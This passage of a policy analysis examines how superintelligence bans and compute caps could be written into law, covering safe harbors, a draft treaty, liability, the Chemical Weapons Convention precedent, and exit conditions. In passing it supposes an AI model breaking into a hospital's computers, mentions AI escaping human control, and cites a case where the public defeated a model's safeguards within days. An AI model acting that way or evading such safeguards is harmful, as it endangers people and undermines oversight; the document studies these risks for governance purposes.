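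|---|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbor | Yes | The company proves its compute total | Chip records, training code, records of any parent models |
| Rebuttable presumption of legality | Yes, until the government shows that it has the forbidden ability | The company proves its compute total, then the government proves the ability | The same records, plus capability tests and the company's internal forecasts |
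| No protection | No | A regulator can require the company to prove that the model lacks the ability; a prosecutor must still prove guilt | Capability tests, and evidence of what the company knew |

With a full safe harbor, the company wins once it proves that its total compute was under the cap. The only possible dispute is over how to count the compute. The company can keep the model, sell it or use it to build a successor, provided that the successor also stays under the cap. Officials can lower the cap for future runs, but this model remains legal. In effect, the cap replaces the ban, and the company doesn't have to report its discovery unless another law requires it.

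Under a rebuttable presumption, the company may rely on the cap until someone produces evidence against the model. Independent testers could repeat the company's experiment, and the successor would be strong evidence. To punish the company as well as take the model away, the government might also have to show that the company should have foreseen the danger. Warnings from staff, small trial runs that had already shown rapid improvement, and a secret training method would all help to prove that. A company whose algorithms are ten times as efficient as the best published ones knows that officials set the cap without those algorithms in mind, so it has less excuse for relying on it.

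The weakness of this rule is that the company holds most of the evidence. If it never tests for the forbidden ability, it may keep the presumption indefinitely. Drafters could address this by granting the presumption only after the company has run a required set of tests and given officials the results.

If staying under the cap gives no legal protection, the model became illegal as soon as it acquired the ability, perhaps halfway through training and weeks before anyone noticed. The small size of the run might help the company show that it hadn't expected this, but wouldn't make the model lawful. This rule enforces the ban most fully, but it makes honest reporting dangerous, because a company that reported the model would be confessing to possessing an illegal system. An executive facing prison might delete the model and say nothing, and officials would then never learn that 6 × 10^23 FLOP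 had been enough to produce the ability.

Under any of these rules, the law should spell out what a developer must do after such a discovery. The company should shut down every running copy of the model, stop training, secure the parameters against theft, and immediately tell the regulator about the model and anyone else who has a copy. It shouldn't delete the model on its own initiative, because officials need to know which methods produced it before they can set a new cap. Once they know this, they can supervise the model's destruction, a job that Sanders and Casar give to their proposed federal department.

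Their bill comes closest to offering no protection for staying under the cap, since its permanent ban and its clause on precursors apply regardless of compute. MIRI's treaty is harder to classify.

### A ban by any means, and runs without oversight

Article I of the treaty forbids each country to develop superintelligence "by any means". It also forbids countries to conduct or allow work that would "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". Article IV allows anyone to conduct training runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval" from the technical body.

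Suppose a small company uses a new algorithm to train a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and the model turns out to be a large step toward superintelligence. The company could argue that Article IV permitted the run. Article I covers only activities "as described in this Agreement", and the treaty's definition of dangerous AI activities refers to Articles IV through IX for details. The company could say that if Article IV doesn't restrict small runs, they can't be among the forbidden activities.

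A government could reply that a training run exempt from oversight can still be illegal, just as drivers who don't need approval for each trip still have to obey the speed limit. This is the better reading if the model is a superintelligence, because "by any means" has no exception for small runs. If the model is only a step in that direction, the company's argument is stronger. In that case, the government might do better to rely on Article VIII, which restricts research into more efficient training methods however little compute the researchers use. If the company used only familiar methods and a better selection of data, it might have a good defense, depending on whether officials counted the data work as restricted research.

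The treaty also doesn't fully specify what should happen next. The duty to halt and report covers only runs above the thresholds. The technical body can pause monitored runs and test declared models, but it wouldn't know about this one. Each country must provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries in restricted research, and officials could read that broadly to include a surprising model, but no article directly requires the company to report it.

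Scher and colleagues intended Article I to cover accidents. They contrast it with an international protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, noting that this wording wouldn't stop anyone from making one by accident. They made their ban broader because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal. A full safe harbor for small runs would defeat that purpose, so they probably didn't mean to create one. They could rule it out by adding that nothing in Article IV permits conduct that Article I forbids.

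### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, already contains a clause of this kind. Its annex has three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. Inspectors use the schedules to decide what to check. According to the *Annex on Chemicals* (2019), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

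The definition is much wider. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone makes, stores or uses it for a purpose the treaty allows. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, applies whether or not the chemical is on a list, so it also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the example of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people.

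Purpose is hard to prove, so the treaty adds a test that inspectors can apply. The type and quantity of a chemical must fit the peaceful purpose its owner claims. A laboratory might hold a few grams of a nerve agent to test antidotes, but it wouldn't need several tons for that.

A series of poisonings showed why the wider definition matters. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The schedules hadn't changed since 1997 and didn't include it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how the treaty's members then argued over how to extend the most restrictive schedule. One proposal described two families of molecules broadly enough to include at least 300 billion possible structures. Critics objected that some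 of these might not be very toxic. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven structures. The members adopted both proposals, along with two other Russian additions, and the new entries took effect in June 2020.

In August 2020, within three months of that change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that wasn't on the expanded list. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The poison was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but if the schedules had been a safe harbor for unlisted chemicals, a chemist could have produced a legal poison by changing a few atoms in a listed one.

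A compute cap could work like the schedules, determining which training runs inspectors examine while the ban applied to every model. Officials would probably need to update the cap faster than diplomats updated the schedules, since the change after Salisbury took 27 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap left unchanged for that long would become about twelve times too loose.

But the Convention regulates chemicals by their purpose, and a superintelligence ban can't rely on purpose. Chlorine is safe enough in a water treatment plant because the operators control what happens to it. People who want to ban superintelligence doubt that anyone could control one, so a developer's peaceful intentions wouldn't make it legal. A ban could more easily borrow the Convention's test of type and quantity. If a company declares a medical model but trains it on a huge collection of computer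 code, the mismatch is a good reason to investigate, even if the run is under the cap.

The wider definition also didn't settle who was responsible for poisoning Navalny. Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, and a team was ready, but the visit never happened. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia for answers about the case. A general ban can make an unlisted chemical or a small model illegal, but investigators still need access to find out what happened.

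### Aguirre's safe harbor from strict liability

The "safe harbor" in *Keep the Future Human* is much narrower than permission to build a superintelligence. In an appendix, Aguirre proposes treating the creation and operation of highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers and operators would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused. A victim would have to prove that the system did the damage, but not that anyone had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the cost.

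A developer inside a safe harbor goes back to ordinary liability, which in the United States usually depends on fault. Keep the Future Human lists five ways to qualify:

- The model's training and operation stay below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.
- The AI is weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- The AI is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
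- The AI is passive, with little ability to act without direct human control, even after modest changes.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

Most of these claims require an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A developer using the compute threshold needs only credible estimates of training compute and maximum running speed. Under Aguirre's caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running, the threshold could be at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall within the 10^26 FLOP training limit, but Grok-3 and Grok 4 would exceed it.

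The harbor doesn't exempt anyone from the plan's other rules. The company in the example above used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold, but if its model were general and autonomous enough to count as AGI, the company would still have needed approval for its safety plan before training. If it trained the model without approval and the model later broke into a hospital's computers, the patients would have to prove fault, but the missing approval would help them. Executives and directors would also be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, presumably even inside the harbor, because that liability already depends on fault. In the most egregious cases they could face criminal penalties.

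The tenfold margin shrinks as algorithms improve. At threefold progress a year, it lasts

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then after 2.1 years a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP when the rules began. A developer could then match the most powerful system the original cap allowed and still avoid strict liability. At tenfold progress a year, this would take one year. The agency that lowers the cap would therefore have to lower the safe harbor's compute limit too, and the appendix doesn't make this automatic. If the agency lowered only the cap, by a factor of three each year, the cap would fall to the safe harbor's limit after 2.1 years, and every model that was still legal to train would meet that limit.

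Liability is also a poor tool against human extinction. It works when a victim survives to sue and the company can pay, but extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a company can't lose more than its own assets. To prevent extinction, Aguirre's plan relies on the caps and on official approval. It uses liability to make companies careful about lesser dangers.

### Building just under the line

Developers like a compute threshold because they can check whether a planned run complies before spending any money, which they can't do with a threshold based on a model's abilities. Investors and insurers would also find a clear number easier to work with, and a company that knows it won't be prosecuted for a small run can go ahead with useful work.

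The number also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly outside Aguirre's safe harbor, and expects a 2 percent chance that the model will cause $5 billion of damage. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $100 million. Inside the safe harbor, if victims could prove fault in one case out of four, the expected cost would be $25 million. Cutting the run to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore lowers the company's expected liability by $75 million, about two-thirds of the cost of training at the prices Scher and colleagues use. About five weeks of algorithmic progress would make up for the lost capability.

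Developers will crowd just under a hard cap whatever legal protection comes with it, since nobody may exceed it. The law can still influence how they behave there. With a full safe harbor, a company training at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP has no legal reason to avoid dangerous abilities, and it has a strong commercial incentive to get as much as it can from the allowed compute. If the ban still applies below the cap, the company has to care about what abilities the model ends up with. A safe harbor that required testing would keep much of the legal certainty, because developers could find out in advance which tests they had to run.

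The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill apply, according to its sponsors' summary, to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. A prosecutor could argue that a company circumvents the pause if it deliberately trains with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. That argument is surely wrong if the company has simply built a smaller model. The answer is less obvious if it has divided one large project into several runs to stay under the threshold.

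This kind of uncertainty is tolerable when the penalty is a fine, but the bill allows up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare that sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a developer can train a model without knowing what it will be able to do, whereas nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident. It would be unfair to imprison an engineer because a model under the legal limit turned out to have an ability that nobody had reason to expect. It would also be unwise, because the threat of prison would discourage engineers from reporting such abilities.

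The law can treat the developer and the model differently. Staying under the cap could protect people from punishment for the training run if they did the required tests and didn't ignore clear warnings, but it wouldn't entitle them to keep the model. Officials could order its destruction without proving that anyone was at fault, much as health inspectors can destroy contaminated food that a shop bought in good faith. Prison would be for people who knowingly exceeded the cap, or who learned what they had built and then hid it, copied it or kept it running.

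## Who can change the cap, and when it ends

Even a well-chosen compute cap will soon be out of date, so a law also has to specify who may change it, what happens when they disagree, and how the restrictions end. MIRI's treaty covers the first two points in detail but has no article on the third.

### The rules in MIRI's treaty

The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, can make emergency changes to the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last thirty days, and either the United States or China can let one lapse by withholding its approval on the Executive Council. The two governments also appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General.

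This emergency power suits a sudden discovery better than ordinary progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by about 9 percent in thirty days, and few people would call that an emergency.

The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't specify whether the Director-General can reissue a change that has lapsed. It also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but leaves unclear whether a government can use that veto during the first thirty days. If it can, an emergency cut lasts only until one of the two governments objects.

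Other countries have little say. They can recommend amendments and attend the review conferences, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the rules for every member country. The Council can add members, but each would also have a veto.

### What happens when nobody agrees

Under the consensus rule, neither government can raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP alone. Scher and colleagues write that the rule makes their agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". But it also lets either government veto a cut to the cap. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under the same cap, so a government that wants a looser ban can get one by vetoing the cuts needed to keep it as strict.

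A cap that fell on a schedule unless the Council stopped it would reverse this default. The table compares the two rules after a two-year deadlock by the effective compute of a training run at the cap, measured against the algorithms in use when the treaty began.

| Actual yearly improvement in algorithms | Cap stays at 10^24 FLOP | Cap falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
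| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Under either rule, the government that likes the default has the stronger position. If the treaty's restrictions on research worked and algorithms improved by only 1.2 times a year, the falling cap would be about six times too strict after two years, and the more cautious government could refuse to correct it. Both countries would then go without useful models. For someone who fears superintelligence, that is still a much better mistake than the hundredfold loosening in the bottom row.

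The draft treaty gives the more cautious government another way to get a lower cap, though it doesn't describe it as one. It doesn't limit the grounds on which American or Chinese inspectors can refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP. If China vetoed a cut in the cap to 10^23, American inspectors could still refuse every run above 10^23 in both countries. China could retaliate by refusing every run that needed approval, and the dispute might stop nearly all monitored training.

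The process for adding to the list of approved techniques is also cautious, because either government can veto an addition. If the governments deadlock, new algorithms stay out of monitored runs, but officials also can't lower the cap.

### Aguirre's international agency

*Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that could lower the cap solely because algorithms had improved, but would need very strong evidence of safety to raise it.

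Aguirre doesn't give a voting rule. The agency agrees on the first limits "via discussion with the signatories", which could mean anything from consultation to unanimous consent. If every government had to approve each cut, Aguirre's plan would have the same problem as MIRI's. Only an international agreement can lift the prohibition on models above the cap, so one reading is that the agency may lower the cap by itself but governments must jointly agree to raise it. No single country could then loosen the ban by blocking a decision. But governments would have to let an international body tighten the limits on their companies without their consent, and the United States and China might well refuse to join on those terms.

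### Ending a ban and raising a number

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets scientific agreement and public support as conditions for a single decision, whether to allow superintelligence. But officials can raise a cap in steps, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^25, then 10^26, and so on.

Nobody knows which of those steps would first make superintelligence possible. Officials could approve several modest increases and end the ban in practice without asking whether its conditions had been met. If they required consensus on superintelligence before the first increase, they might block models of GPT-4's scale, which people already use, for decades.

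Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions:

- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years
- consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI

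They add that leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. These conditions are in the paper's discussion, not in the treaty's articles, which make the agreement permanent. Legally, the technical body could raise the cap whenever neither government objected, and the two governments could remove the ban by amendment without the agreement of scientists or the public.

The drafters don't expect the restrictions to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or someone would evade the ban. It suggests using the time until then to develop biotechnology that makes human researchers far more intelligent, so that they could build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt. That would be very hard to turn into a condition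 for raising a cap, since governments would have to decide how intelligent the researchers must be and then trust the researchers' judgment.

### Candidate exit conditions

Finke (2026) covers this question most fully, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement with a compute cap like MIRI's. He calls any test for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and any condition that ends the agreement altogether a "termination condition".

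Finke first looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, but none specifies what would have to be achieved before the whole agreement ends. They mostly set out how a single country can leave, and some have a time limit. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, was set to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension.

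Finke then graded possible conditions on four criteria: accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability (whether governments can tell when they are met), sovereignty (how much freedom they leave each country), and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
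| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A time limit is easy to check, but developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the last years preparing a huge training run. If lifting the cap required a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident. A clean record would also be weak evidence that lifting the cap would be safe, since it would come from models trained under the restrictions. And if the cap could rise only after particular countries joined a global project, any of them could keep it in place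 by staying out.

Progress in safety is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction in the next 25 years. But governments might then reject the estimate because they weighed the risks differently or were more or less cautious than the experts.

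More specific tests would leave less room for argument, but developers might pass them too easily. Finke describes an AI system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that relaxed the cap after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that failed.

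Another approach, which Aguirre suggests, is to demand mathematical proof. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements. Finke notes that many people developing AI treat this as impractical. If they are right, a cap that depended on such proof might never rise.

Finke proposes a five-year cap without choosing among these tests. During those years, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The conditions would need the governments' approval. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem before they agreed on limits, but would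 impose limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

This gives experts time to study a problem that nobody can yet specify, and lets governments reject conditions they consider too lax or too strict. But if the governments can't agree on conditions or an extension, the agreement presumably ends, so a government that wants to resume large training runs can reject every proposal. NATO's 32 members and China make 33 parties. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of accepting a set of conditions, the chance that all would accept is 51 percent. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide for everyone if unanimity looked too unlikely.

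If a cap stayed unchanged for five years, the effective compute it allowed would grow 243-fold at threefold annual progress, more than two of the tenfold steps that officials might later debate. Officials would have to define each step in effective compute, or keep lowering the cap until the first condition had been met, to control the pace of relaxation. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve alignment.

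### Leaving early

A government that loses an argument about the cap can threaten to withdraw. Both proposals allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events. Finke recommends four months' notice, while MIRI's treaty requires twelve.

Finke bases the figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data center. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

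MIRI's rule is meant to prevent that race. During the twelve months, the departing country must hand over or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries may still attack its AI projects afterward if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering its data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

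### Review by an agency instead of a cap

A government could also have officials judge each model instead of setting a fixed cap. Amodei (2026) outlines such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the law would be an alternative to a ban on superintelligence, not a way to enforce one.

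Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

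The outline's one number is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model could help to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

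Review by an agency avoids several problems with a cap. Officials could stop a small model that used dangerous new algorithms and allow a large one that only drove cars. They wouldn't have to wait for two governments to agree on a new limit. Under Amodei's outline, a company that satisfied the regulator would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with that rule in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary that is otherwise critical. Amodei would also let US states pass stricter laws in most areas, so they could compensate for a lenient federal agency.

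But an agency that wants to block a training run has to decide before the model exists, with the same limited evidence that led MIRI to propose regulating compute. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies. The group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development than rely on officials to review safety arguments.

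Review also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a different US framework, under which a government center must test each model before release but can't block the release. If the center misses its deadline, the developer can release the model. An overworked agency would loosen the rules by doing nothing, as a deadlocked Council would under MIRI's treaty. A law could avoid this by treating a missed deadline as a refusal, though the agency's delays would then hold up companies.

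Drafters who start with judgment often go back to numerical thresholds. Anthropic's June framework (2026) would use revenue and spending thresholds to help decide which developers the rules cover. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a leaked draft bill from the company that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures are precise, but officials would have to forecast the harm, whereas they can calculate a training run's planned compute from its design.

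### Who holds the power

Whoever has the power to stop a training run could abuse it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving that power with the industry and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The objection applies most directly to Anthropic's voluntary measures. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes these steps as experiments and not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them when it likes.

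If the power belongs to a government, officials could use it to help a favored company or punish a critic. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A numerical cap offers more protection, because a company can show a court that its run was below the limit. But officials could still lower the cap just before a company's planned run or exempt its rivals.

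MIRI's treaty sets a numerical compute cap but also leaves a great deal to discretion. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. The treaty requires American and Chinese inspectors to agree, which makes it harder for either government to favor its own companies, but inspectors don't have to explain a refusal. The treaty could at least require them to publish their reasons, as it already requires of a country that attacks another's data center.
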